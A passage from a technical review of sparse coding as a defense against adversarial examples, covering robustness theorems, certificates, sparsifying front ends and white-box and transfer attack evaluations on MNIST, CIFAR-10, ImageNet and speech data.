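Romano and colleagues also trained networks with three such layers on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and found them consistently more robust to FGSM than feedforward networks with the same number of parameters. The theorem doesn't explain this result, because the networks used a few rounds of an iterative solver instead of exact minimization and learned their own filters. Romano and colleagues also acknowledge that real images violate some of the theorem's assumptions. FGSM is too weak an attack to rule out masked gradients in a network that repeats its computation many times.

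Cazenavette, Murdoch and Lucey (2020), in *Architectural Adversarial Robustness*, proposed deep pursuit to stop errors from accumulating. It computes the codes of all l layers together by minimizing

Σ_j ( ½ ‖a_{j−1} − Φ_j a_j‖² + λ_j ‖a_j‖₁ )

where a₀ is the image. Each layer's code must now explain the layer below and also be easy for the layer above to reconstruct, so information flows in both directions. The sum is equivalent to a single sparse coding problem with one large dictionary. Skip connections add further blocks to this dictionary and lower the smallest coherence it can have.

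Joining the layers helps only modestly. Each first-layer atom gains an entry of −1 that links it to the second layer. This raises the atom's length to √2 and halves its normalized overlap with other first-layer atoms. An overlap of 0.6 becomes 0.3, which raises the limit from one active unit to two, but the limit now applies to the total number of active units across all layers.

On CIFAR-10, deep pursuit with skip connections beat layered basis pursuit under FGSM after very few iterations, while deep pursuit without them needed more iterations to catch up. Cazenavette and colleagues trained the step sizes for classification, and the reconstruction error rose during the last few iterations, so the networks were not really solving the stated problem. Their FGSM accuracy also kept improving after the training error had leveled off, while the FGSM accuracy of feedforward networks declined. PGD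 with many steps would help show whether this late improvement came from a more distant decision boundary.

### Groups of atoms

Cazenavette and colleagues had no stability proof for the joint problem. Szeghy and colleagues' theorem covers it because it allows different penalties for different parts of the code. The theorem also covers group sparsity, where the penalty is the sum of the Euclidean lengths of groups of coefficients, so the atoms in a group tend to switch on and off together. Every atom in an active group counts toward s.

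Szeghy and colleagues tested group sparsity with a dictionary of 300 atoms in 100 dimensions. Each code had 32 active atoms, in eight groups of four. By the Welch bound, the guarantees cover at most six active atoms, even for the best dictionary of this size. The researchers say their experiments lie outside the theory, partly because the solver recovered only about half of the group combinations perfectly. Group sparsity still gave perfect accuracy on the synthetic data under small perturbations from a 20-step gradient attack, while ordinary basis pursuit did poorly even without an attack. The network was given the true groups in this test, but they are unknown for natural images.

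On MNIST, the most robust of the three sparse coding methods passed only the length of each group to the classifier. Feedforward networks trained to predict these lengths did better under large perturbations, but the comparison isn't fair because they were tested only on transferred perturbations. Adding a training term that widened the gap between active and inactive groups slightly helped two of the sparse coding methods and harmed the third.

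### The encoder gap

*Adversarial Robustness of Supervised Sparse Coding* uses a similar gap to avoid assuming that images are exactly sparse. Each atom's slack is λ minus the absolute value of its inner product with the residual. The slack is zero for an active atom and measures how far an inactive one is from becoming active. The encoder gap τ_s is the smallest slack among the atoms that remain after excluding the s atoms with the least slack. Anyone with the trained model can compute it for a given image.

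If a perturbation has length at most ν and τ_s > 2ν, the code changes by at most

ν / √(1 − η_s)

where η_s is the restricted isometry constant, the largest fraction by which the dictionary can change the squared length of a code with s active atoms. The reason is geometric. In basis pursuit, neither the residual nor the reconstruction can move farther than the image does. No atom's slack therefore changes by more than ν, and the atoms outside the chosen s stay silent. Both codes then use only those s atoms, and the dictionary can't shrink the difference between them by more than the factor √(1 − η_s).

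A larger s can cover larger perturbations, but it loosens the bound on how far the code moves. In the earlier example of two atoms with an overlap of 0.8, λ is 0.1 and the silent atom has an inner product of 0.08 with the residual, so its slack is 0.02. With s = 1, the theorem covers perturbations up to 0.01, and the code moves no farther than the image. Suppose all other atoms are orthogonal to these two, with a slack of 0.1. With s = 2, the theorem then covers perturbations up to 0.05, but the code may move up to 1/√0.2, or about 2.24, times as far as the image. Nearly parallel atoms produced the same amplification in the example of the two pen strokes.

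Combining this with the margin ρ gives a certificate for a linear classifier. The label can't change under any perturbation of length

ν ≤ min( τ_s/2, ρ√(1 − η_s)/c_W )

where c_W is the largest distance between the weight vectors of two classes. Calculating η_s exactly is intractable, so in practice one substitutes an upper bound, the largest total overlap between one atom and any s − 1 others. The certificate is lost when this total reaches 1, for instance if one atom overlaps ten others by 0.1 each and s is 11.

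On synthetic data with 120 atoms in 100 dimensions and a coherence of 0.054, PGD changed no labels within the certified radius, as the theorem guarantees, and the true limit was somewhat larger than that radius. On 200 MNIST test images, the certified accuracy (the share of images classified correctly and certified at a given radius) was comparable to that of randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common prediction. The sparse coding certificate is deterministic and takes little compute, whereas randomized smoothing gives a guarantee that holds only with high probability, needs many evaluations per image, and requires a separate model for each noise level.

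The slack can't exceed λ, so the certified radius can't exceed λ/2. The two MNIST models use λ = 0.2 and λ = 0.3, which limits their certified radii to 0.10 and 0.15 for images scaled to a length of at most 1. Raising λ increases the largest possible radius but leaves the classifier with less detail.

These certificates apply to a trained model and real images, so they are much stronger evidence than a theorem about ideal data. But the MNIST dictionary had only 256 atoms for 784 pixels, so the Welch bound didn't apply, and a term in the training loss pushed the atoms toward orthogonality. Orthogonal atoms don't inhibit one another, so basis pursuit reduces to a threshold on each unit. The guarantee is therefore strongest when the units compete least. For convolutional dictionaries, the conditions on coherence may be prohibitive, according to the paper.

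The paper also bounds the difference between the robust loss on training images and on new ones. The bound is proportional to √((d + 1)p/m), where d is the number of pixels, p the number of atoms and m the number of training images. With 784 pixels, 256 atoms and MNIST's 60,000 training images, the square root alone is 1.8, and the full bound exceeds the largest possible loss. The certificates for individual images don't depend on this bound.

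### Keeping the largest wavelet coefficients

*Sparsity-based Defense against Adversarial Attacks on Linear Classifiers* (Marzi, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues, 2018) analyzes a simpler front end with no inhibition. The front end expresses an image of N pixels in a wavelet basis, whose functions are localized and orthogonal, keeps the K largest coefficients and sets the others to zero. Without the front end, an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can shift a linear classifier's output by ε‖w‖₁, which grows in proportion to N. If the front end keeps the same coefficients after the attack, only the part of the perturbation along those K basis functions reaches the classifier.

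For classifiers with random weights, Marzi and colleagues proved that the front end reduces an attack's effect by a factor of about K/N if the attacker ignores the front end, and by K/N times a power of log N if the attacker accounts for it. An attacker can lower a retained coefficient by at most Mε and raise an excluded one by as much, where M is the largest ℓ1 norm of a basis function. The smallest retained coefficient must therefore exceed 2Mε to guarantee that the set of retained coefficients stays the same. A function spread evenly over 16 pixels has an ℓ1 norm of 4, so at ε = 0.25 the retained coefficients would have to exceed 2.

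The experiment used a linear classifier for the digits 3 and 7 and retained 2% of the coefficients. The perturbation budget was 0.25 on pixels scaled from −1 to 1, which is 0.125 on the usual scale from 0 to 1.

| Attack | No front end | Front end |
|---|---|---|
| None | 98.20% | 98.59% |
| Ignores the front end | 0% | 97.31% |
| White-box | 0% | 94.62% |

The 94.62% is a measured accuracy and not a certified one. The white-box attack is a single step,

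e = ε · sign(P w)

where P projects the weights onto the basis functions retained for the clean image. This is the best possible attack only while that set stays the same, and it makes no attempt to change the winners, which is how attackers exploit other winner-take-all layers. When the front end kept more coefficients, the white-box attack did worse than the one that ignored the front end, a sign that it was missing adversarial examples. Marzi and colleagues explained that it was then attacking the wrong subspace, and noted that better iterative attacks would be easy to devise.

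Gopalakrishnan, Marzi and colleagues (2018) ran such attacks in *Robust Adversarial Learning via Sparsifying Front Ends* and extended the analysis to neural networks. A rectified network is linear as long as no unit switches on or off, so the linear theory applies approximately to small steps. They tested a four-layer convolutional network on all ten digits at ε = 0.2, on the scale from 0 to 1, with a front end that kept 3.5% of the coefficients. PGD with 100 random restarts reduced accuracy to 5.12% without the front end and to 61.04% with it. The front end lowered clean accuracy only from 99.31% to 98.97%.

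This is a more serious evaluation than the single-step attack. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues computed the gradient in three ways: by BPDA, by projecting onto the retained basis functions, and by repeatedly updating that projection. PGD with restarts reduced accuracy to 64.62%, 65.48% and 61.04%, respectively. An iterative attack without restarts had left accuracy at about 75%, so the result depended heavily on where the search began, and more restarts might lower accuracy further. The researchers reported no gradient-free attack. The theory also failed to predict which images the network would still classify correctly, since the retained coefficients changed about as much in those images as in the ones it misclassified.

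### Sparse principal components

In September 2025, Steunou, Druilhe and Saue (2025), in *Sparse Representations Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Network Classifiers*, certified a design in which the weights are sparse and the code need not be. Sparse principal components analysis finds directions of high variance that each use only a few pixels. If W is the matrix of these directions and a linear classifier with weights u reads the result, the label is safe exactly up to the radius

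margin / ‖Wᵀu‖₁ for an ℓ∞ budget, and margin / ‖Wᵀu‖₂ for an ℓ2 budget

These formulas hold for any linear classifier. Sparsity helps only if it shrinks the denominator more than it shrinks the margin, and Steunou and colleagues acknowledge that sparsity doesn't guarantee a large margin.

The argument for sparsity works better for ℓ∞ than for ℓ2. Their MNIST components used about 5% of the 784 pixels, or 39. A direction of length 1 spread over 39 pixels has an ℓ1 norm of at most √39, about 6.2, compared with up to 28 for one spread over all 784. For ℓ2, ordinary principal components are orthogonal and have length 1, so the largest factor by which W can stretch an input is exactly 1. They argue that sparsity lowers this factor, but it can't be less than 1 for sparse components of length 1, which need not be orthogonal.

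The experiments fit this pattern. Steunou and colleagues put a small nonlinear network on top of the components, so the exact certificates no longer applied. On MNIST, under FGSM with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.1, accuracy stayed above 95% with sparse components and fell below 80% with ordinary ones. The gap was wider under PGD with 40 steps. With small ℓ2 budgets, the two kinds performed similarly on MNIST. Sparse components had only a slight advantage under the gradient-free Square attack on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 (airplanes and frogs). Masked gradients could have inflated the larger gains under gradient attacks, though Square may have been too weak to separate the two designs.

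## Can sparse coding clean an adversarial image before it is classified?

A sparse code can also filter an image before it is classified. The front end encodes the image with a few atoms, rebuilds it from them and passes the result to a standard classifier. This discards anything the chosen atoms can't express, and researchers hoped it would remove most of a perturbation while leaving the object recognizable. In some designs, the classifier takes the code itself as input, or a second network turns the code into a new input.

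If the code minimizes the sparse coding objective, a small perturbation Δx has a simple effect. As long as the same atoms stay active, the rebuilt image x̂ changes by

Δx̂ = Φ_A (Φ_Aᵀ Φ_A)⁻¹ Φ_Aᵀ Δx

where Φ_A again contains the active atoms. This is a projection, as in the wavelet front end of Marzi and colleagues, so only the part of the perturbation that these atoms can express gets through.

Suppose a patch of 48 numbers has 48 orthogonal atoms, of which three are active and the others don't match the patch at all, and let λ be 0.1. A perturbation that shifts every atom's match by 0.05 has length 0.35. The 45 inactive atoms stay inactive because 0.05 is below λ, so only a length of 0.09 reaches the classifier. But an attacker who knows which three atoms are active can put a perturbation of the same length entirely into them, and all of it reaches the classifier. Test results therefore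 depend heavily on whether the attacker took the front end into account.

### Perturbations made for another network

*Classifiers Based on Deep Sparse Coding Architectures are Robust to Deep Learning Transferable Examples* (Springer, Strauss and colleagues, 2018) tested a network with several sparse coding layers, in which higher layers send feedback to lower ones. The network had learned without labels to reconstruct 64 × 64 photos of faces together with pictures of the people's names. Its top layer turned each photo into a code of 512 numbers, which a linear classifier used to decide whether the person was the actor Halle Berry. For comparison, Springer and colleagues fine-tuned five standard convolutional networks on the same task.

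The adversarial images were 150 test photos perturbed with an iterated version of FGSM to fool a DenseNet121, one of the five convolutional networks tested. The DenseNet's accuracy on them fell to about zero. When the same images were shown to the other models, the remaining four convolutional networks did much worse than on photos with random noise of the same strength, while the sparse coding model's accuracy hardly changed.

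All five convolutional networks had started from weights trained on ImageNet, so they probably relied on similar features, and a perturbation made for one was likely to work on the others. The sparse coding model had different training data, a different objective and a different architecture. A small arithmetic example shows how much such differences can matter. Suppose a network is roughly linear near an image and its gradient has n entries, all of size a. A direct ℓ∞ attack shifts its output by naε. If a perturbation made for another network has the right sign at only a fraction p of the pixels, the shift is

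(2p − 1) · naε

With p = 0.55, this is a tenth of the direct effect. A direct attack of 0.8/255 could then fool a network that only just withstands transferred perturbations of 8/255. A failed transfer attack mainly shows that the two networks have different gradients.

Springer and colleagues acknowledged that their model was open to direct attack. They considered its gradient difficult to compute, so they estimated it by changing one pixel at a time, and the resulting perturbations fooled the model. They also measured how far the transferred perturbations moved each network's last hidden layer, relative to the normal spread of its activity. The figure was 0.05 for the sparse coding model and 0.08 for InceptionV3. InceptionV3 lost accuracy despite this small shift, so a small average shift is weak evidence of robustness.

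### Stratified convolutional sparse coding

Sun, Tsai and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Defense by Stratified Convolutional Sparse Coding*, built a front end that rebuilds the input image as a sum of small filters placed at various positions, with an ℓ1 penalty on their coefficients. A dictionary with too few filters blurs the image, but one with too many can rebuild the perturbation. They therefore sorted the training images into clusters, four for CIFAR-10 and ten for ImageNet, and learned a small dictionary for each, usually with 64 filters. A new image gets the dictionary of the cluster that contains most of its nearest training images. They then retrained the classifier on rebuilt clean images.

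The main tests used attacks that did not take the front end into account. The table gives the accuracy of a VGG-16 on CIFAR-10. Perturbation size is the ℓ2 norm of the perturbation divided by that of the image, so 0.04 is very roughly 5/255 per pixel.

| Attack | Size | No front end | Front end |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 93.0% | 90.1% |
| FGSM | 0.08 | 58.2% | 85.7% |
| FGSM | 0.04 | 65.2% | 87.2% |
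| Iterated FGSM | 0.04 | 18.0% | 88.0% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.04 | 9.4% | 89.0% |

The Carlini–Wagner attack did the most damage without the front end and the least with it. Its minimal perturbations tend to leave an image just beyond the decision boundary, where slight processing can move it back across. Replacing the clusters with a single dictionary for all images changed the results here by no more than about half a point.

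Sun and colleagues also ran attacks that took the front end into account. In one, they applied FGSM to the sparse coefficients and built the attacked image from the result. At a perturbation size of 0.04, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell to 25.2%, compared with 87.2% under the FGSM attack that ignored the front end. With BPDA, which replaces the front end with a smooth approximation on the backward pass, accuracy on ImageNet fell to 1%.

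For their CIFAR-10 test, Sun and colleagues combined the front end with adversarial training. It kept 42% accuracy under BPDA at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.031, far more than the cleaning methods they compared it with. Athalye and colleagues measured 47% for adversarial training alone at the same budget. The networks differed, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but they give no evidence that the front end itself added robustness.

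Sun and colleagues designed the defense mainly for attackers with limited knowledge, and they listed the difficulty of computing its gradient as one reason it works. The gradient is easier to compute than this suggests, because with the filters fixed, the projection formula gives the exact derivative wherever the set of active atoms stays the same. An attacker could use that derivative instead of a BPDA approximation.

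### A neuromorphic chip and a model retina

Two further studies rebuilt images with the LCA, and again the attackers ignored the front end. In *A Neuromorphic Sparse Coding Defense to Adversarial Images*, Kim, Yarnall and colleagues (2019) ran the algorithm both in ordinary software and on Loihi, an Intel chip whose artificial neurons communicate by spikes. They took 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that the undefended classifier got right and changed one or three pixels in each, using an evolutionary search that needs only the classifier's outputs. They compared sparse coding with two standard ways of removing detail.

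| Cleaning method (best setting) | ResNet, one pixel | ResNet, three pixels | DenseNet, one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5% | 27.6% | 74.3% |
| LCA in software | 83.2% | 72.8% | 83.7% |
| LCA on Loihi | 76.2% | 66.9% | – |
| Gaussian blur | 86.5% | 78.9% | 82.8% |
| JPEG compression | 76.7% | 70.7% | 79.7% |

Blurring did better than sparse coding on the ResNet and slightly worse on the DenseNet. Kim and colleagues preferred sparse coding because it distorted the image less for each point of accuracy it recovered and its accuracy depended less on the choice of settings. However, a single wrong pixel is easy to smooth away, so this attack is an easy test for any cleaning method. The evolutionary search also needs no gradients, so an attacker could just as well run it on the cleaned output, though each query would require computing a sparse code.

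A year later, in *Modeling Biological Immunity to Adversarial Examples*, Kim, Rego and colleagues put a cell-by-cell model of the retina before the sparse coding stage. Simulated photoreceptors, horizontal, bipolar, amacrine and ganglion cells convert the image into spikes, partly at random. The model adds up the spikes over 128 milliseconds and multiplies the image by the totals. A hierarchy of LCA layers then reconstructs the result, and a pretrained ResNet50 classifies the reconstruction.

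A PGD attack on the bare ResNet50 reduced its accuracy on 1,000 ImageNet images from 56.0% to 9.5%. The retina model raised this to 30.2%, and adding sparse coding raised it to 35.4%, so most of the recovery came from the retina model. With both stages, accuracy on clean images was 48.8%. Feedback from higher layers changed accuracy on attacked images by only 0.3 points.

These perturbations were also easy to disrupt. JPEG compression at quality 75 raised top-five accuracy on attacked images from 17.7% to 51.6% and left clean accuracy almost unchanged at 55.8%. Kim and colleagues didn't report an attack on the full pipeline, which would have to average its gradients over the random spikes. They presented the model as an argument for more research on biological vision, not as a comprehensive defense.

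### Keeping only the signs of the strongest coefficients

Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks*, went much further in attacking their own defense. Their front end for CIFAR-10 first cuts the image into 225 overlapping patches of 4 × 4 pixels, each with 48 color values. It then computes the inner product c_l of each patch with every atom d_l in a dictionary of 500 atoms, learned from clean images with the usual ℓ1 objective. For each patch, it keeps the T coefficients that are largest in absolute value, with T = 15 in the main version.

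The third step discards everything about a surviving coefficient except its sign:

output_l = sign(c_l) · ‖d_l‖₁ if |c_l| ≥ 3ε‖d_l‖₁, and 0 otherwise

The factor ‖d_l‖₁ is a fixed weight for each atom, so in effect every coefficient becomes 1, −1 or 0. An attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε can change c_l by at most ε‖d_l‖₁, a third of the threshold. For an atom with an ℓ1 norm of 5 and ε = 8/255, the largest possible change is 0.16 and the threshold is 0.47. A coefficient of 0.8 can fall only to 0.64, which leaves its output the same, whereas in an ordinary layer the whole change would reach the classifier. The attacker can't reverse the sign of any output, but can still push coefficients between 0.31 and 0.63 across the threshold or change which 15 atoms are selected.

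Finally, a decoder with three convolutional layers turns the codes into an array the same size as the original image, and a ResNet-32 classifies it. Bakiskan and colleagues trained the decoder and classifier together on labeled clean images, so the decoder's output doesn't have to look like the input.

Bakiskan and colleagues' front end learns its dictionary by sparse coding but encodes images with a winner-take-all rule. Its atoms don't inhibit one another according to their overlap, so several nearly identical atoms can all be among the 15 winners. The different encoding affects how far the results apply to sparse coding, because Lundquist (2020), in *Exploring the Potential of Sparse Coding for Machine Learning*, found that the nonlinear encoding, rather than the learned dictionary, helped classification. Lundquist also reported that sparse coding made classifiers trained on clean images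 more robust to adversarial examples.

### The random version and a transfer attack that beat the white-box one

An earlier version of this front end shows how misleading its gradients can be. In *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2020), the encoder kept the top 50 coefficients and then dropped each with a probability of 95%, in both training and testing. The network averaged its outputs over ten random draws. PGD, using gradients averaged over 40 draws and a smooth curve in place of the quantization step, left 61.3% accuracy at 8/255. Perturbations made on an adversarially trained classifier, without knowledge of the front end, were more effective and left 57.8%, which is a sign of gradient masking.

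Bakiskan and colleagues then found a much stronger attack. They built a copy of the network with the same encoder but a decoder trained to reproduce the image. The copy's front end is close to the identity function, so BPDA with the identity works on it. The perturbations they computed on the copy reduced the real network's accuracy to 39.5%. They repeated both attacks after removing one component at a time:

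| Version | Clean | White-box | Transfer from copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full design | 80.1% | 61.3% | 39.5% |
| No thresholding or quantization | 81.7% | 38.5% | 38.0% |
| No random dropping | 76.9% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| No top-50 selection | 65.7% | 23.4% | 30.0% |

Thresholding and quantization seemed to add 23 points under the white-box attack but added less than two under the transfer attack, so almost all of their apparent benefit came from giving the attacker worse gradients. Without random dropping, the white-box attack hardly worked, but the transfer attack still fooled the network on more than half of the images it had classified correctly.

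Selecting the strongest coefficients raised accuracy under both attacks, but it isn't enough on its own. Bakiskan and colleagues also tested a plain autoencoder, trained with labels, that kept 50 of 500 channels, and its accuracy under white-box attack was 0.06%.

### Attacks with substitute gradients and many restarts

The 2021 version has no randomness, which makes it easier to evaluate. Its output is still flat almost everywhere with sudden jumps, so Bakiskan and colleagues attacked it with BPDA. They replaced the quantization step with a smooth curve, which gave stronger attacks than the identity did. They also let the gradient pass through the top 30 coefficients instead of the top 15, so that it included atoms that had narrowly missed selection.

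The attack in the main comparison takes 40 steps from each of 100 random starting points. All the networks use the same ResNet-32 classifier. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean images against stability under perturbation.

| Defense | Clean | ℓ∞, ε = 8/255 | ℓ2, ε = 0.6 | ℓ1, ε = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 43.3% | 52.1% | 20.0% |
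| TRADES | 75.2% | 45.8% | 51.4% | 21.2% |
| Front end | 85.5% | 37.3% | 60.5% | 47.1% |

The front end was less robust than adversarial training under the ℓ∞ attack but more robust under the other two. It was also more accurate on clean images. These results would be a considerable achievement for a defense trained only on clean images, if they held up.

The ℓ2 and ℓ1 columns somewhat favor the sparse coding defense, because both rival networks were trained only against ℓ∞ perturbations. A fairer comparison would use rivals trained against the norm being tested. The ℓ1 attack may also be weak. As the paper describes it, each step follows the whole gradient, scaled to a fixed ℓ1 length, while the most efficient ℓ1 step changes only the pixel with the largest gradient. This weakness would affect every row of the table, but perhaps not equally.

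The ℓ∞ figure depends strongly on how the attack spends its effort:

| Starting points | Steps from each | Gradient passes through | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | Top 15 | 57.1% |
| 10 | 40 | Top 15 | 46.9% |
| 10 | 40 | Top 30 | 44.6% |
| 100 | 40 | Top 15 | 38.4% |
| 100 | 40 | Top 30 | 37.3% |

Going from 10 to 100 starting points lowered accuracy by 7 to 8 points, and Bakiskan and colleagues did not test more than 100. If another tenfold increase had the same effect, accuracy would fall to about 30%. The 37.3% is therefore an upper bound on robust accuracy, and probably not a tight one. The first two rows also show that 400 gradient steps from ten starting points lowered accuracy more than 1,000 steps from one. Following the substitute gradients soon stops improving the attack, and its success depends largely on where it starts. The adversarially trained network's accuracy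 was much steadier. With a loss based on output differences, it was 42.05% after 50 restarts of 100 steps in the 2020 study and 42.03% after 100 restarts of 40 steps in 2021.

Choosing T = 15 may have slightly inflated the front end's accuracy under attack, because selecting a version partly on that accuracy favors one on which the attack happened to do badly. Bakiskan and colleagues tried six values of T and chose 15 for its balance of clean and attacked accuracy. Under the strongest attack on each version, accuracy ranged from 32.6% to 37.5% with no clear trend, and T = 15 was near the top.

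### Smoothed gradients and attacks by query

Some of the other checks are reassuring. Accuracy fell to zero once the attack budget was large enough, as it should. The 2020 transfer attack also left similar accuracies on versions without randomness, 34.7% for T = 50 and 39.4% for T = 1. Because two quite different attacks gave results in the same range, the true accuracy is less likely to be close to zero. However, the 2021 paper gives no result for the transfer attack on the T = 15 network, although that attack was the strongest in 2020.

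Averaging the gradient over nearby points lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. However, Bakiskan and colleagues averaged over only 40 points, all within one attack step of the current image, and ran the attack for 20 steps from a single starting point. Breaking k-winners-take-all, which has similar jumps in its output, took far more averaging over a much wider range, so doing the same might also break this defense.

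The results of query-only attacks at first seem to strongly favor the front end. A decision-based attack uses only the predicted label. It starts from an image of another class and moves towards the original while the label stays wrong. One such attack ended at an average ℓ2 distance of 3.04 from the original for the front end and 0.88 for adversarial training. HopSkipJump, a newer attack of this type, ended at 3.43 and 2.08, respectively.

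The white-box attacks found many adversarial examples closer to the original images than those the decision-based attack found. With an ℓ2 budget of only 0.6, the white-box attack fooled the front end on 29% of the images it had classified correctly, not far below the 34% for adversarial training. The ℓ∞ attack, whose budget limits perturbations to an ℓ2 length of 1.74, fooled it on 56%. Jumps in the front end's output apparently keep the decision-based attack from finding these closer examples, so the large distances measured with that attack add little evidence of robustness.

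A third query attack, ZOO, estimates the gradient by changing one pixel at a time. It succeeded on 7 of 100 images with the front end and on all 100 with the other networks. Bakiskan and colleagues explained that a small change to one pixel usually doesn't change any quantized coefficient, so the estimated gradient is zero. They concluded that the attack doesn't apply to their defense, rather than that the defense is secure against it.

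### Later attacks

No independent attack on this front end or on Sun and colleagues' seems to have been published since. Both are also missing from *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025), the largest collection of defenses prepared for automated attack. Carlini, Rando and colleagues searched for defenses with public code, got those from 46 papers to run, and asked AI agents to break them. The best agent at the time reduced accuracy to less than half its clean value on 11 of 51 implementations.

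The agents did break some related designs. They reduced the accuracy of a k-winners-take-all network from 85.0% to 2.0%, and that of MagNet from 71.1% to 0.1%. MagNet cleans images with an autoencoder and was one of the methods Sun and colleagues compared theirs with. Each attempt cost between about $0.50 and $4, and coding agents have improved greatly since. Bakiskan and colleagues have published their code, so an independent test with more restarts, wider averaging and the 2020 transfer attack would now be fairly cheap.

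## Are networks with built-in sparse coding layers robust to white-box attacks?

A sparse coding layer can also replace an ordinary convolutional layer inside a network, passing its code to the next layer without reconstructing the image. Every step is differentiable almost everywhere, so a white-box attacker can compute exact gradients. But computing them takes some care, and several reported robust accuracies depend on whether the attacker took that care.

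### Gradients through sparse inference

The layer finds its code by repeating a simple step. In the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm (ISTA), the step is

a_{t+1} = S( a_t + η Φᵀ(x − Φa_t) )

The product Φᵀ(x − Φa_t) measures how well each atom matches the part of the image that the current code leaves unexplained, and η is the step size. The soft threshold S moves every value towards zero by ηλ, stopping at zero. Kasenbacher, Ehret and colleagues (2024) point out in *WARP-LCA* that the discrete version of the LCA with this threshold is equivalent to ISTA.

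One way to get the gradient is to unroll the iterations, treating each step as a layer of an ordinary network and applying the chain rule. Let J_t hold the derivatives of the code with respect to the pixels after t steps. Then J_0 = 0 and

J_{t+1} = D_t [ (I − ηΦᵀΦ) J_t + ηΦᵀ ]

D_t keeps the rows of the units that pass the threshold at that step and sets the others to zero. The last term is the direct effect of the pixels on each unit's drive, and the effect of inhibition comes from the overlaps in ΦᵀΦ.

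The other way is implicit differentiation, which uses only the final code. Once the code has settled, J no longer changes from step to step, and solving the equation for J gives the formula that Luther and Seung used for small changes in the code. If g_A is the gradient of the loss with respect to the active coefficients, the gradient with respect to the pixels is

∇_x L = Φ_A (Φ_Aᵀ Φ_A)⁻¹ g_A

Implicit differentiation requires solving one linear system, whereas unrolling has to store or recompute the state at every step. The difference can be large because, according to Kasenbacher and colleagues, the LCA typically needs hundreds of iterations. With unrolling, a 100-step PGD attack on a layer with 500 iterations takes 50,000 forward iterations and as many backward for each starting point.

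The two methods agree only if the code has settled. Take the earlier pair of atoms with an overlap of 0.8, at the image (1, 0.3), where both units are active. With η = 0.5, the gradient of a₁ develops like this:

| Steps | Gradient of a₁ | Angle from atom 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0) | 0° |
| 2 | (0.59, −0.12) | 11° |
| 10 | (0.83, −0.81) | 44° |
| 20 | (0.94, −1.15) | 51° |
| Settled | (1, −1.33) | 53° |

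For a network that stops after two steps, the second row gives the correct gradient, and implicit differentiation would give the gradient of a different function.

On the settled code, an attack that treats the inhibition as constant needs a perturbation of length 0.54 to silence unit 1, instead of 0.33, so an evaluator who made this mistake would overestimate the distance by about two thirds. A programming shortcut can cause a larger error. If the layer learned its dictionary without labels, training the rest of the network doesn't require gradients through it, so the implementation may not record them. The gradient with respect to the pixels is then zero or missing, and PGD returns the original image.

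### Attacks on unrolled networks

Some networks consist entirely of such unrolled steps, with weights learned from data, and output the sparse code instead of a class. *Adversarial Attacks On Deep Unfolded Networks For Sparse Coding* (Wang, Wu and Zhang, 2020) was the first study of attacks on these networks. Existing attacks worked, and the researchers were surprised to find that the existing defenses they tried were useless.

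They also designed an attack that removes one chosen element from the code, and a black-box attack that doesn't need the network's parameters or its data. Removing an element matters when the code itself is the desired output, for instance when each coefficient represents a source in a recorded signal.

These results may not fully apply to layers that solve the sparse coding problem itself. *Revisiting Sparse Convolutional Model for Visual Recognition* (Dai, Li and colleagues, 2022) notes that the output of a network with learned steps is not guaranteed to be a sparse code for any particular dictionary.

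### LCANets

Earlier tests of sparse coding front ends mostly assumed attackers who knew little or nothing about the sparse coding stage. Teti and colleagues tested one under a full white-box attack. Their LCANets are ResNets whose first layer is a convolutional version of the locally competitive algorithm (LCA). This layer learns its dictionary from unlabeled data, and the remaining layers learn from labeled data. Earlier networks modeled on V1, such as VOneNet, needed neural recordings or hand-designed filters.

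LCANets were tested on recognizing human actions in the video datasets UCF-101 and HMDB-51 and on classifying CIFAR-10 images. Their clean accuracy was competitive with that of standard networks, and their accuracy under various image corruptions was significantly higher. The comparison on corrupted CIFAR-10 images also included VOneNets and an adversarially trained ResNet18.

The black-box attack used a method by Ilyas and colleagues that estimates the gradient from the network's outputs. It saves queries by assuming that the gradient changes little from one step to the next and between neighboring pixels. Under this attack on UCF-101, the LCANet was competitive with a VOneNet and an adversarially trained ResNet50. Teti reports that, on the same dataset, the LCANet was not robust to PGD with full knowledge of the LCA layer.

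The white-box result is more conclusive than the black-box result, because gradient masking can't explain a successful attack. The black-box attack was evidently too weak to find many of the adversarial examples that PGD found.

Teti and colleagues present the failure as contrary to previous hypotheses about sparse coding. It doesn't necessarily contradict the results of Paiton and colleagues, who measured how large a perturbation had to be to fool a network, without limiting its size. If an ordinary network fails at 1/255 and a sparse coding network fails at 2/255, the sparse coding network needs twice the perturbation, but both have zero accuracy at 8/255. LCANets also have many ordinary layers after the sparse coding layer, and Paiton and colleagues had expected the benefit to shrink as the classifier on top became more complex.

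### Sparse coding in several layers

Bakiskan and colleagues suggested in 2021 that sparse coding in intermediate layers could spread resistance to an attack across the network. Dibbo, Teti and colleagues (2023) tried this on speech in *LCANets++*, using recordings of the words "yes", "no" and "stop" converted to mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which compactly describe how a sound's spectrum changes over time. The plain network had two convolutional layers. The LCANet replaced the first with an LCA layer, and the LCANet++ replaced both, with batch normalization between them to keep the code from becoming too sparse. For the attack experiments, they set λ to 1, which they expected to give sparser and more robust codes.

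The attacks changed the MFCCs directly, with ε as the ℓ∞ budget. Chance accuracy for three equally common words is 33%.

| Attack | Network | ε = 0 | 0.01 | 0.016 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Plain | 86.6% | 43.9% | 19.6% | 10.8% | 1.7% |
| FGSM | LCANet | 93.9% | 26.1% | 12.3% | 9.2% | 6.2% |
| FGSM | LCANet++ | 95.0% | 67.9% | 41.8% | 41.7% | 41.4% |
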